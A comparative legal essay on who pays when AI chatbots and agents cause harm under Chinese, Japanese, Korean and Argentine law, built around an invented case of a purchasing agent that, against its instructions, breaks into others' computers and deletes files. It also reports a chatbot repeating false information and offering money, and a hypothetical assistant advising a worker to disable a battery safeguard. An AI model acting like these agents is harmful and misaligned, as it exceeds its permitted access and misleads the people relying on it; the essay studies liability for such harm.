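Some statutes presume fault unless the defendant disproves it. The Personal Information Protection Law does this for whoever decides why and how to handle personal information. In *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任*, an article on AI systems that generate false personal information, Zhu (2026) would apply this presumption to companies that handle such information and ordinary fault liability to everyone else. The statute counts deletion as a form of handling, so the presumption might also help someone whose personal files an agent has destroyed.

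Strict liability applies only where a statute provides for it, as with animal keepers and highly dangerous activities. An employer must pay for harm that its staff cause in doing their work. Unlike a German employer, it cannot avoid liability by proving that it selected and supervised them carefully. As in England, this rule does not cover AI agents.

The producer of a defective product is strictly liable too, and the victim can choose to claim from the seller instead. Businesses as well as consumers can use this rule, but businesses cannot claim under the new EU directive. If software counted as a product, a Chinese reseller could be a convenient defendant when the developer is abroad.

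On 7 September 2026 China's Supreme People's Court issued its first general guidance on AI disputes, a 24-article Opinion (*最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》*, 2026). The Opinion confirms that fault liability applies unless a statute provides otherwise. Judges should consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what its developer and provider did to prevent harm, and how far the user could foresee and control that harm. The Opinion is not a formal interpretation of the Civil Code, so a court would still have to base its judgment on the Code.

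### The Hangzhou chatbot case

*全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (Song and Wu, 2026), a report from the Supreme People's Court's newspaper, describes how the dispute began. On 29 June 2025 a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a university. The chatbot gave him wrong information about a campus that, according to Sixth Tone, a Chinese news site, did not exist. When Liang objected, the chatbot repeated the error and offered 100,000 yuan (about 14,400 dollars) in compensation if it was wrong. After Liang entered details from the university's website, the chatbot acknowledged the mistake and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there, claiming 9,999 yuan from the company that developed and ran the chatbot.

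The court held that an AI system cannot make a legally effective promise or act as anyone's agent, representative or messenger. It also considered whether the promise was the company's own, but the company had not used the chatbot to communicate any such commitment or given any outward sign that it would be bound by the chatbot's output. The judges also did not think Liang could reasonably rely on a randomly generated offer of money.

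These reasons would not protect a company that sets up an agent to buy things. Under China's E-Commerce Law, a contract made through an automated system binds the party that uses it. If the purchasing agent in the hypothetical accident ordered stock online, the trading company would owe the price. Air Canada's chatbot is a harder case, because the airline provided it to answer questions about the airline's services. A Chinese court might well find it reasonable to rely on such a chatbot, but the Hangzhou judgment does not settle the point.

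Liang also wanted compensation for the wrong information itself. He said it had cost him the chance to apply, as well as the expense of checking the facts and suing. The court classed this as pure economic loss. Harm to property or reputation can itself indicate that an act was unlawful, but for pure economic loss, the judges looked for a breach of a duty of care. They set out three such duties for providers of generative AI:

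- to screen strictly for content that the law prohibits;
- to tell users prominently that answers may be wrong, with specific warnings when major interests are at stake;
- to use the industry's usual methods of making answers more accurate, such as having the model look up documents before it answers.

In a comment published with the report, Cheng Xiao, a law professor at Tsinghua University, explains that a provider is automatically at fault if its system generates prohibited content, but only has to make reasonable efforts to ensure that output is accurate. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, adds that the court expected more of services in sensitive fields such as healthcare and counselling.

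The court found no fault because the company had displayed warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat window, and its system looked up documents. Liang also had no evidence of a loss, and the judges thought the wrong information had not materially influenced his decision about where to apply. He lost, and neither side appealed. The standard of care did not decide the outcome, since a claim without proven loss would also have failed under strict liability.

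### From wrong answers to harmful actions

The Hangzhou court gave four reasons for refusing to apply product liability. A general chatbot has no specific purpose against which to test its quality. Its text is not usually highly dangerous, and its provider cannot sufficiently foresee or control that text. Strict liability might also hold back the industry.

Most of these reasons are weaker for an AI agent that takes actions. A purchasing agent has a specific purpose, and testers can check whether it stays out of other people's computers. It can do harm directly, for example by deleting files. Its developer cannot predict every step but can restrict what the agent can do.

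Even so, the Opinion seems to favour fault liability for software. Sun Haoliang, a legal scholar, explains in Legal Daily's *规则转译* (2026) that AI products with a physical form, such as self-driving cars, fall under product liability, and that courts should consider their purpose, their ability to learn and how much control the user has when judging whether they are defective. Sun treats generative AI differently because it mainly outputs information and does not directly injure people. An agent that breaks into computers fits neither description, since it has no physical form but does more than output information.

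Yablonskaya (2026) also finds in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* that the Opinion treats software more leniently than robots and other physical AI. But she points to official commentary under which developers and providers owe a higher duty of care, relative to users, as a system becomes more autonomous. This could matter a great deal to victims because it makes the companies most likely to be able to pay more responsible.

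Chinese courts have held AI companies liable in other cases. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a platform to pay 10,000 yuan because its image generator had produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the court held the platform directly liable because its system had generated the images autonomously. People's Court Daily's *技术不是“免责牌”，人工智能提供者需承担更多社会责任* (2026), on the drafting of the Opinion, mentions another case in which a court held a provider liable after its AI invented criminal charges.

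The Opinion makes a provider liable for generated content that harms someone's reputation or privacy if the provider fails to act promptly after the victim notifies it. A similar rule would do little for victims of a break-in, who usually find out only after the damage is done. Liu (2026) reports in *最高法发布首部涉人工智能司法裁判规则文件* that nobody can escape liability in copyright cases merely because AI generated the content. Developers who deny infringement must also produce evidence about their training data and how the model works. The same duty would help victims of AI agents.

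### Proposals for an "electronic person"

Chinese scholars took up AI personhood soon after the European Parliament's resolution of February 2017. That year Yuan Zeng argued for a "limited legal personality". He thought AI systems should be able to hold rights and duties because they could make decisions independently, but that the law would need special liability rules for them because they could not fully bear the consequences of their actions. In 2018 Guo Shaofei defended an "electronic person", partly on historical grounds. He argued that legal personhood had never depended on being human, since the law had once denied it to some humans, such as slaves, and had later granted it to companies.

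Most Chinese civil lawyers have rejected these proposals. Wu Handong, an intellectual property scholar, objected in 2017 that a robot is neither a living human nor a group of humans with a common will, and that humans or companies still control it. Yang Lixin, who specialises in liability law, accepted in 2018 that intelligent robots have something resembling a personality, but he classed them as things and would apply product liability to the harm they cause.

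Wu's point about human control is weaker now that AI agents are more autonomous. Yang's is more durable because it gives victims an existing defendant, although it depends on courts treating the agent as a product. Guo's history shows that a legislature could create an electronic person, but not that this would leave victims better off.

If the legislature extended the Civil Code's rule on children to AI agents, deployers might have to pay any compensation that an agent's own property couldn't cover. When a child harms someone, compensation comes first from any property the child owns, and the guardian must pay the rest. A guardian who supervised the child properly may owe less but does not automatically escape liability. Like the duty of German parents, this duty could apply to deployers without making the agent a legal person.

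Cheng says that Chinese scholars now strongly disagree over whether liability should be fault-based or strict. Xu (2025), in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿*, is among those who want to limit the damages providers owe. He argues that their fault is usually mere carelessness and that they should not pay for downstream losses from content their systems generate. His argument concerns content that infringes rights such as reputation, so it would do little to protect a developer whose agent itself deleted the victim's files.

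### Rules for agents and findings of fault

China has no general AI law yet. The state planning agency said in July 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Most measures specific to agents are technical standards or voluntary commitments.

Cao (2026) reports in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* that a national standard on connecting AI agents introduces "digital ID cards" for them. The standard covers everything from registering agents and issuing credentials to their use of outside services, according to Darth Sahara (2026) in *Китай создал национальный стандарт для ИИ-агентов с идентификацией и контролем доступа*. These IDs could help a victim find out whose agent broke into their computer, if the records identify the deployer.

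The voluntary commitments help victims less. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) describes an industry agreement on how agents handle personal information. In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent, launched a broader convention on AI agents. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) lists the convention's eight measures, which include better security and user protection but no compensation scheme.

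China's binding rules on human-like AI, in force since 15 July 2026, cover services that offer continuing emotional interaction. They exclude customer service and work assistants, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國施行AI擬人互動服務管理辦法* (2026), so they would not apply to a purchasing agent.

Administrative rules can still affect liability, because courts use them to decide how much care to expect. CTILS reports that the court in the Hangzhou case relied on the government's interim measures on generative AI, which require providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy but not to guarantee it. The court also counted in the company's favour that it had completed the required security filings and assessments for its model.

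The agent standard could come to play a similar role. A developer that gave its agents no credentials and kept no record of their access to outside services might struggle to show that it had taken care. But courts should not give too much weight to compliance, since a properly registered agent can still break into a stranger's computer. The interim measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, so they impose no duties on a company that only uses an agent for its own purchases.

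### The invented accident

Under the Civil Code, the purchasing agent itself owes nothing, and the trading company is not liable as an employer. Unless a special statute applies, neither victim can recover anything if both the trading company and the developer took reasonable care.

Courts have not yet decided whether the presumption of fault for personal information would help the private person. The trading company could argue that it never decided to handle this person's data. The private person might also claim for the emotional loss of irreplaceable family photographs. The Code allows such claims for objects of personal significance, but only if the loss causes serious distress and the defendant acted deliberately or with gross negligence. A court would first have to accept that digital photographs count as such objects.

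The wholesaler has a better chance than it would in Germany, because the Hangzhou court did not rule out compensation for pure economic loss. The wholesaler would have to show that one of the companies breached a duty of care towards it. China's Cybersecurity Law supports such a duty, because it forbids people and organisations to break into or disrupt others' networks. No court appears to have decided whether a company breaks that law when its agent acts against instructions.

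The wholesaler may also be able to sue under competition law. Jiang (2026), in *AI firms penalized for fake product review scheme*, reports that a Hangzhou court ordered two AI providers to pay a social media platform 100,000 yuan over mass-produced fake endorsements. However, those providers were using AI specifically to produce fake endorsements, whereas the trading company had told its agent not to break in.

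If both companies were careless, the victims might not be able to recover the full amount from the developer. Under article 1172, people who separately contribute to the same harm each owe only their own share, or equal shares if a court cannot determine those shares. In CCTV News's *新闻1+1丨人工智能纠纷案件，有了裁判“标尺”！* (2026), Shen Weixing, a Tsinghua professor, says the Opinion applies this rule to accidents involving cars with driver assistance. Each company would owe the full amount only if its own carelessness had been enough to cause all the harm.

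The table shows what each victim would receive in euros if the law allowed both claims and the developer paid its share.

| Who is liable | Private person | Wholesaler |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neither company | 0 | 0 |
| Trading company alone | 3,125 | 46,875 |
| Both, in equal shares | 13,125 | 196,875 |
| Both, with 80% for the developer | 19,125 | 286,875 |
| Developer alone | 20,000 | 300,000 |

The developer might avoid liability if it had released the agent as free open-source code and disclosed its functions and risks. People's Court Daily's *以人为本智能向善* (2026) describes such an exemption among the Opinion's rules on intellectual property, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a break-in. A Chinese court could hear a claim against the foreign developer because the harm occurred in China. But if the developer had no assets there, the victims would have to enforce the judgment abroad.

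## Japan and South Korea: liability under German-style codes

Japan and South Korea took much of their private law from Germany, but neither copied the German list of protected interests, so someone who carelessly causes a purely financial loss can owe compensation in both countries. Neither has followed the EU in treating software as a product for product liability purposes, so people harmed by an AI agent must normally prove that somebody was careless.

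### Fault in Japan

Article 709 of Japan's Civil Code makes liable anyone who intentionally or negligently infringes another person's "rights or legally protected interests", as translated on the government website Japanese Law Translation. The legislature added "legally protected interests" only in 2004, but the courts had protected more than rights for decades. The turning point was a 1925 case about a Kyoto bathhouse called Daigaku-yu. A tenant had bought the goodwill of the business and lost it when the lease ended and others took over the bathhouse. Japan's highest court held that goodwill deserved protection even if it was not strictly a right.

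Japanese courts limit large financial claims mainly through the rules on negligence and causation. In 2007 a train killed a 91-year-old man with dementia who had wandered onto the tracks in Aichi. The railway company sued his family for about 7.2 million yen, mostly the cost of sending delayed passengers by other routes. The trial court awarded the full amount and the appeal court about half. The Supreme Court awarded nothing in 2016, because the man's wife and son had no legal duty to supervise him. None of the three courts rejected the claim on the ground that the railway's loss was purely financial.

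Three other articles might apply to AI agents by analogy. Under article 715, an employer is liable for harm that its employees cause in the course of its business. The article gives employers the same defence of careful selection and supervision as section 831 of the German code, but Japanese courts almost never accept it. Extending the article to software would therefore make deployers almost strictly liable.

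Article 717 of Japan's Civil Code covers damage caused by defective structures on land. The possessor is liable unless it took the necessary care to prevent the damage, in which case the owner is liable regardless of fault. Courts have read "structure" broadly, and in 1971 the Supreme Court applied the article to a railway crossing without proper warning equipment. An automated warehouse might qualify, but an agent running on a rented server is hard to classify as a structure on land.

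Article 718 makes an animal's possessor liable unless the possessor managed the animal with reasonable care for its kind and nature. Applied to an AI agent, this rule would shift the burden of proof to the deployer, as section 831 would in Germany, but a careful deployer would still owe nothing. No Japanese court appears to have applied any of the three articles to software.

### Why software is not a product in Japan

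Japan's Product Liability Act of 1994 makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of negligence. According to the Cabinet Office (2025), the legislature has amended it only once, to change the time limits for claims. The Act applies to manufactured or processed movables, and Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) explains that lawyers take this to mean tangible objects. Software supplied on its own is therefore outside the Act, although software inside a machine can make the machine defective.

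The line can be hard to defend, because the same advice can cause the same harm whether or not the Act applies. In one example from the economy ministry, a warehouse robot's battery overheats. The robot's built-in assistant, a language model, attributes this to a faulty temperature sensor and advises a worker to switch off the charging safeguard, and the battery catches fire. The ministry thinks the Act could apply even if the model runs on a separate computer, because the manufacturer supplies the assistant as part of the robot. The Act would not apply if the worker had got the same advice from a general chatbot.

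Updates also cause a problem, because liability under the Act depends on whether the product was defective when it was delivered. The ministry's experts disagreed about a robot that becomes dangerous after a faulty update. Some would apply the Act only if the robot already had a flaw on delivery that made an update necessary. Others would treat each update as a new delivery of the software that controls the robot. The second view suits frequently updated AI better, but it stretches the meaning of "delivery", which the Civil Code uses for handing over physical things.

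The Japanese Act is broader than the EU's rules in that businesses can claim under it for damage to their property. According to slides the Cabinet Office published in December 2025, a company can claim even if its only loss is the cost of a recall. A wholesaler harmed by an agent built into a machine could use that example to argue that financial loss alone is enough for a claim.

The Consumer Affairs Agency is reviewing the Act in light of the EU directive, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*. In the same guide, Yamada, Komori and colleagues (2026) see no clear direction yet on whether to extend the Act to software developers.

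### The economy ministry's guidance

Because there were few judgments on harm involving AI, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) asked ten legal and technical experts how existing law would apply to it. The resulting *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026) has no legal force. METI stresses that only courts can decide how the law applies, and that they might not adopt its views. According to the August 2025 minutes of the experts' first meeting, one participant objected to a working title that lawyers might read as "rules", because the group did not want to change concepts such as negligence. Judges may still find the guidance persuasive because they have little else to consult.

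METI divides AI systems by how people use them. With "assistive" systems, a human makes the final decision and owes the same care as someone working without AI. The developer mainly has to explain the system's limits, but may also have to build in safeguards against risks the user cannot easily foresee or control.

"Substitutive" systems act without a final human decision. A system belongs in this group only if it brings benefits that would be difficult to achieve with a human involved and the process as a whole is at least as accurate and safe as a reasonable person doing the same work. The deployer must set up and run that process carefully, but does not have to check every output. More is expected of the developer, because nobody is there to catch the system's mistakes before they harm someone.

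The idea comes from Japanese Supreme Court cases in 1993 and 2003 about cash machines. When a thief withdrew money with someone else's card or passbook, no clerk had made a decision that a court could examine, so the judges asked whether the bank had designed and managed the whole withdrawal system with enough care.

Four of METI's seven hypothetical cases involve assistive systems. A lorry driver who follows a route planner onto a road that is plainly too narrow is probably negligent, and so is a lawyer who relies on precedents that an AI system invented. The suppliers are unlikely to be liable if they explained the systems' limits. The other two assistive cases involve an advertiser whose image generator happens to produce a celebrity's likeness and a landlord whose screening software treats women unfavourably. Users cannot easily spot these problems from the output, so developers may have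 to do more about them. In the landlord's case, the developer knew of the bias and neither corrected it nor warned anyone.

The fifth case shows how a careful deployer can avoid liability. An inspection company uses AI to search X-ray images of bags for metal. Under set conditions, the system finds about 98% of objects measuring a millimetre or more, and humans check the uncertain images. In the fourth year, the system misses a two-centimetre blade, which injures a customer. METI thinks the inspection company owes nothing if it built and ran the process properly. The customer can still claim from the bag's manufacturer, which is strictly liable for the bag. If a purchasing agent deletes someone's files, that person has no equivalent manufacturer to sue.

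The sixth case concerns warehouse robots. The seventh concerns AI agents and is much shorter because METI thinks methods for assessing their risks are still changing too quickly for detailed advice. In it, a company that sells online courses lets an agent answer customers' questions. The company's records show that a course does not qualify for a public subsidy, but the agent finds a more encouraging claim on the internet and recommends the course to a customer, who enrols. A court would ask whether the company had chosen an agent that could answer such an important question reliably, or should have had a human answer it. Telling customers that an AI system is answering and may be wrong would count in the company's favour.

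METI's agent gives bad information, like the Hangzhou and Air Canada chatbots, but does not break into anything. Still, the two categories make it harder than it seems to excuse an agent's bad behavior. If a purchasing agent is not safe enough to replace a human buyer, a human should make the final decisions, and leaving the agent unsupervised suggests negligence. If the deployer claims that the agent is safe enough, it needs evidence, which would be hard to find after the break-ins of 2026.

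A Japanese court can help victims prove their claims by ordering a party to produce documents, such as logs and test results. If the party refuses, the court can accept the claimant's account of what they contain. Trade secrets may be exempt, depending on how much the claimant needs them and how much disclosure would hurt the company. METI also thinks courts might infer negligence from the circumstances, as they have in some medical cases, but only exceptionally.

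Causation can be just as difficult. METI imagines a company using an inspection system that finds 70% of dangerous objects when a careful company would have used one that finds 90%. Out of 100 dangerous objects, the worse system misses thirty and the better one ten. If those ten are among the thirty, the better system would have saved twenty of the thirty victims, so there is a two-thirds chance that the company's negligence caused any given victim's injury. Japanese courts normally require "a high degree of probability", and two-thirds may not be enough. In some lawsuits over Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, district courts instead reduced the damages in proportion to the probability. Each victim here would then get two-thirds of their loss, but METI expects courts to use this approach rarely. The same difficulty would arise if a deployer had skimped on monitoring software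 that stops most but not all break-ins.

### The AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, does not give victims a new claim. Only one of its 28 articles, article 7, is really addressed to companies, and the Act contains no penalties, according to a One Asia Lawyers Group newsletter (2026). Article 7 asks companies to make good use of AI and to cooperate with government policy. Guidelines issued under the Act in December 2025 promote voluntary, risk-based governance (Clifford Chance, 2026).

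METI thinks a company that followed the government's separate AI Guidelines for Business could more easily show that it took reasonable care, though whether it followed them would not by itself decide a negligence claim. In July 2026 the cabinet promised to keep the whole system under review, so the Act may become stricter.

### South Korea's Civil Act and Product Liability Act

Article 750 of South Korea's Civil Act requires anyone who intentionally or negligently causes loss to another by an unlawful act to pay compensation. Articles 756, 758 and 759 deal with employers, structures and animals much as the Japanese code does, and Korean courts also rarely accept the employer's defence.

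Article 750 has no list of protected interests, but South Korea's Supreme Court has used foreseeability to limit claims for lost profit. In a 1996 case, a driver hit an electricity pole in an industrial area and cut power to a factory. The court held that the driver could have foreseen damage to the machines and materials then in use, but not that the factory would stay shut long enough to lose profits. English and German courts reach similar results in cable cases by looking at the type of loss. The Korean reasoning is more promising for the wholesaler in the invented accident, because anyone can foresee that stopping an ordering system will stop orders.

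South Korea's Product Liability Act, in force since 2002, also covers manufactured or processed movables. Software on its own is usually thought to fall outside it. But the Civil Act's definition of a thing includes electricity and other natural forces that people can control, which gives claimants a slightly stronger argument than the Japanese definition does. In 2006 a Seoul court heard claims over the Slammer worm, which had disabled much of the country's internet in January 2003 by exploiting Microsoft's database software. The court was willing to treat the software as a product, whether customers got it on a disc or by download, but found no defect. An agent that runs only in the cloud is a harder case, since the customer never stores a copy.

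Since 2018, Korean courts have had to presume that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm if the claimant proves three facts: the harm occurred during normal use, its cause lay within the manufacturer's control, and such harm does not usually happen without a defect. No amendment adding software to the Product Liability Act appears to have passed by early December 2026, so people harmed by an AI agent could rely on this presumption only if a court treated the software as a product.

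### The AI Framework Act

South Korea's AI Framework Act has applied since 22 January 2026. Unlike Japan's Act, it imposes duties on companies. They must tell users when a service relies on generative AI, and developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce their risks. Companies must also manage the risks of "high-impact" systems, in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending, and ensure human oversight of them. Large foreign providers without a Korean office must appoint a local representative.

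The maximum fine is 30 million won, about 20,000 dollars, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. The Act does not make AI a legal person or create a special claim for victims. Buying stock is not on the high-impact list, and a company that only uses an agent for its own purchases is probably a user with no duties under the Act. The developer's duties are more relevant, because a court could treat a failure to assess known risks as evidence of negligence. The representative gives victims a local contact but does not have to pay for the developer's wrongs.

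### The robot bill of 2017

South Korea came closer than Japan to considering electronic personhood for robots. In July 2017, five months after the European Parliament's resolution, lawmakers led by Park Young-sun of the Democratic Party introduced a framework bill on robots. It would have required the government to prepare policies on giving robots this status and on compensation for damage they caused. The bill also contained ethical principles for robot designers, makers and users.

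The bill alone would not have made any robot a legal person. Like the European Parliament, its sponsors left the difficult questions, such as how much money a robot should hold, to the government. The bill lapsed when the National Assembly's term ended in May 2020.

In 2023, South Korea's legislature allowed certified delivery robots onto pavements, where traffic law treats them much like pedestrians, and required their operators to carry insurance. Japan also began applying pedestrian rules to small delivery robots that year. In both countries, a person or company is still liable if a robot injures someone.

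### The cultural argument

Some writers expect Japan and South Korea to accept non-human persons more readily because of their religious and philosophical traditions. In Shinto, natural things such as mountains and trees can be home to *kami*, or spirits. Japanese people hold memorial services for old needles and dolls, and a Buddhist temple in Chiba has held funerals for hundreds of Aibo robot dogs. The roboticist Masahiro Mori argued in the 1970s that robots have the buddha-nature, the potential for enlightenment. In Confucian thought, people become full persons through their roles and relationships, so a machine that reliably filled a role, such as a clerk's, might deserve a status to match, even if nobody knew whether it was conscious. This is the most useful part of the argument for law, which already gives companies a status that doesn't depend on consciousness.

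Surveys give the argument only mixed support. In 2007 Christoph Bartneck and colleagues published a 14-question survey of negative attitudes to robots among 467 people in seven countries. Americans were the most positive and Mexicans the most negative, while the Japanese were less positive than the stereotype suggests. About half the participants came from online communities for fans of Aibo, a robot dog, and most of the others from universities, so the study is a poor guide to national opinion. In 2009 Karl MacDorman and colleagues compared staff at a Japanese and an American university. The Japanese had much more experience of robots, but both groups had warmer associations with humans than with robots and linked robots more closely with weapons.

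More recent results support the argument better. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans playing economic games cooperated less with AI partners than with human ones, while Japanese players treated both alike. In a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries the same year, only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 50% of Americans. But people can be polite to an AI system, or relaxed about it, without wanting it to own property or appear in court, and none of these four studies measured whether people want that.

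The legal record gives clearer evidence that belief in spirits does not naturally lead to legal personhood. Japanese shrines are normally owned by religious corporations, not by their *kami*, whereas Hindu deities in India own their temples. When the Supreme Court ruled in 1974 on a dispute over land at the top of Mount Fuji, it recognised a shrine organisation as the owner, not the mountain or its goddess. In 2010 the city of Nanto issued a robot seal called Paro with a family register naming its inventor as father, but this was symbolic.

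Courts in both countries have refused to let animals sue, in the Amami rabbit and Cheonseongsan salamander cases. Both countries' courts have refused to accept an AI system called DABUS as the inventor on a patent application, in Seoul in 2023 and in Tokyo in 2024, and appeal courts agreed. Germany's Federal Court of Justice also required a human inventor in 2024. Culture may affect how voters respond to a future campaign for AI personhood, but so far it has not led judges in Tokyo or Seoul to rule differently from judges in Germany.

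### The invented accident

In both countries, the trading company would be liable for its purchasing agent only if the company had been careless, unless a court treated the agent as an employee, which is unlikely. The company's instructions not to break in would help its case, but probably not enough if it had given the agent broad access and left it unsupervised. The developer would be liable if it had failed to build in reasonable safeguards or warn its customers. If the company and the developer were both careless, both codes would normally treat them as joint wrongdoers and make each liable to the victims for the whole loss, whereas Chinese law would often divide the loss between them.

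METI's guidance suggests that Japanese courts, like Chinese ones, could hear a claim against the foreign developer because the harm occurred in their country, and that they would normally apply Japanese law.

The private person does not have to show that data is property, because both codes protect interests more generally. However, a court could reduce the award if the person had kept no backup, as the Tokyo District Court did in 2001 when it halved a business's compensation for lost website files. The same reduction would leave the private person with 10,000 euros instead of 20,000.

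The wholesaler has a real chance of compensation for its lost profit, which it would almost certainly not get in Germany. The loss was direct, because the agent entered the wholesaler's own system, and it was easy to foresee. A Japanese court could treat the running of the business as a legally protected interest, as one did with the bathhouse's goodwill. A Korean court would have to distinguish the 1996 factory case.

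The table compares, in euros, what the victims could recover. It assumes that the agent went on the market after 8 December 2026, that the lost data was private and that the private person had a backup policy no court would criticise. For Germany, it also assumes the court treats the data as property and awards the full cost of restoring it. For South Korea, it assumes the court finds the lost profit foreseeable.

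| Situation | Germany: private person | Germany: wholesaler | Japan and South Korea: private person | Japan and South Korea: wholesaler |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent defective, but nobody careless | 20,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the trading company careless, agent not defective | 20,000 | 0 | 3,125 | 46,875 |
| Agent defective and developer careless | 20,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 300,000 |

In every row, the private person does at least as well in Germany as in Japan or South Korea, because the EU directive makes the developer strictly liable and the wholesaler cannot claim a share of the trading company's money. The broader protection in Japan and South Korea helps the wholesaler partly at the private person's expense, unless the developer is also liable.

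## Argentina's bills for companies run by AI, and their recognition abroad

Argentina may soon let people register companies that AI agents run without employees. A government bill in the Senate would allow this, and a rival bill in the lower house would set stricter conditions. Under both, the company, not the AI, is the legal person, so a victim would sue the company. But an online company can harm people anywhere, and a victim in Berlin or Osaka would also need to know which country's law governs the claim and whether local courts accept the company's limited liability.

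### What the government's bill creates

The government's draft *Ley General de Sociedades*, dated 28 May 2026 and sent to Congress the next day, would replace the company law of 1972. It deals with AI in two places, which news reports often confuse.

Article 14 covers the "automated company" (*sociedad automatizada*), a label rather than a new legal form. A company of any type qualifies if it does business through AI agents or other autonomous algorithms and needs no staff for its ordinary operation. It must declare this in its bylaws and include "Automatizada" in its name. These disclosures warn suppliers, but not strangers whose computers the company's agent breaks into. The company is liable with its own assets for harm its AI agents cause.

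Articles 258 to 265 create a new type of company for DAOs, organisations run largely through software. The company's protocol, a set of technical and governance rules, can make its decisions and distribute its profits with little or no human involvement. The definition of a protocol covers any technology, so a protocol could include an AI model. A company that merely keeps its records on a blockchain does not qualify.

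A DAO's members can hold their stakes as crypto-tokens, but the protocol must ensure that only identified members can acquire them. The founding document identifies the protocol, normally by its public address and a digital fingerprint, and the DAO must register any replacement protocol within 30 days. A claimant could therefore check which protocol was running when the harm occurred, although the register might not show every change to an AI model inside the protocol.

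### Who pays under the government's bill

Article 262 makes a DAO liable with its own assets for its debts and for the harm its activity causes, including anything the protocol does automatically. If an AI agent acted against its instructions, the DAO could therefore hardly argue that the act was not its own.

The article does not specify whether the victim must also prove fault. Inside Argentina this may not matter much, because the Civil and Commercial Code already imposes strict liability for risky things and activities and allows compensation for lost profit. If the trading company in the invented accident were an Argentine DAO and both victims were in Argentina, both victims could probably claim and would share its 50,000 euros.

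Article 260 requires a DAO to have at least one human legal representative, whose name goes on the public register and who performs any act that needs a human. Under article 257, this person is liable only for harm resulting from intent, abuse of powers, or a breach of the law, the bylaws or instructions, and not for all the company's debts, as some critics assume. This covers more than serious misconduct, because people can break the law through carelessness. A court would probably reject a victim's argument that every accident involves a breach of the law because the Code treats any unjustified harm as unlawful. That reading would leave the word "exclusively" in article 257 with no effect.

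The promoter, who sets up the DAO, has unlimited liability for debts incurred in forming and registering it. On registration, the company takes over the debts that the promoter legitimately incurred for this purpose, and the promoter no longer owes them. The rule covers, for example, a lawyer's unpaid bill for drafting the founding document, but it would not make the promoter pay for a break-in a year later.

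A representative signs for the company but need not manage it, so the human whom a victim finds on the register may know little about what the protocol was doing. Automated companies that are not DAOs have no special post for a human. They follow the rules for their company type, and for simplified share companies article 257 provides only that humans "may" act as representatives.

The articles on automated companies and DAOs require neither minimum capital nor insurance. Article 2 bars company registries and regulators from adding conditions to the law, so a regulator worried about companies with few assets could not require insurance on its own authority.

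Victims get more help from article 3, under which a court can disregard a company's separate personality if someone uses it to break the law or frustrate other people's rights. The claimant does not have to prove intent to defraud. The court can then make members or controllers pay, as well as anyone who enabled the misuse in bad faith. But judges must apply this power restrictively under the article, and a company's having little money may not by itself count as misuse.

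A DAO's digital records must be publicly verifiable and make it possible to reconstruct what the company owned at any time. A claimant could use them to decide whether suing is worthwhile, but might still be unable to collect. One ground for dissolving a DAO is the permanent loss of access to its protocol, and if the keys to the protocol also controlled the DAO's money, that money may be inaccessible too.

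### The SIMOSO bill

The rival bill, the Cámara de Diputados' *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana* (SIMOSO), would amend the 1972 law instead of replacing it. One of its principles is that every company must have at least one identifiable human who lives in Argentina and is responsible for it.

Article 18 gives automated companies full legal personality and limited liability, subject to conditions. Article 21 requires each of them to appoint a human compliance officer, who answers for the lawful operation of the AI system and for the company's duties to tax authorities, workers and consumers. The Spanish verb *responder* can mean either being accountable or having to pay, so it is not entirely clear whether the officer owes compensation when nobody was careless. Article 20 suggests that the officer does not. It sets up a voluntary register of critical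 AI systems and presumes that the officer of a company that uses the register was diligent, which would be pointless if the officer had to pay regardless of diligence.

If the post stays vacant for more than 30 days, the company's administrators and any members who tolerated the vacancy become personally liable for debts that arose during it. Suppose the officer resigns on 1 March and the company's AI agent breaks into the wholesaler's system on 15 March. If the company appoints a successor on 25 March, limited liability is unaffected. If the post is still empty in April, the administrators and those members owe whatever the company cannot pay, which in the invented accident would be 270,000 euros if the law allowed both claims. A later appointment restores limited liability only for new debts.

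This gives the company a strong reason to fill the post, but not necessarily with someone competent or solvent. A Buenos Aires resident with no savings would satisfy article 21, just as a paid stand-in would satisfy the similar rule that Hoel and Aguirre propose.

Compensation would depend more on article 22, which requires automated companies above a threshold of risk or business volume to carry liability insurance. Regulations would set the threshold, but the article exempts smaller businesses. This exemption serves accident victims poorly, because small companies are the most likely to be unable to pay damages. A small company can also run an agent capable of breaking into thousands of computers. A threshold based on risk alone would work better.

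Article 23 requires companies to keep records from which a court or regulator can reconstruct important automated decisions. SIMOSO also has a harsher rule for DAOs that operate anonymously, under which anyone who governed the protocol in practice or benefited from its activity has unlimited personal liability.

| | Government's bill | SIMOSO |
|---|---|---|
| Human whom the bill requires | Legal representative, for DAOs (art. 260) | Compliance officer living in Argentina, for automated companies (art. 21); contact person, for DAOs (art. 25) |
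| When that human is liable | Intent, abuse of powers, or breach of law, bylaws or instructions (art. 257) | Answers for the system's lawful operation (art. 21) |
| Insurance | No rule for automated companies or DAOs | Above a threshold, with small businesses exempt (art. 22) |
| Records | Must show a DAO's assets (art. 263) | Must allow audits of important AI decisions (art. 23) |
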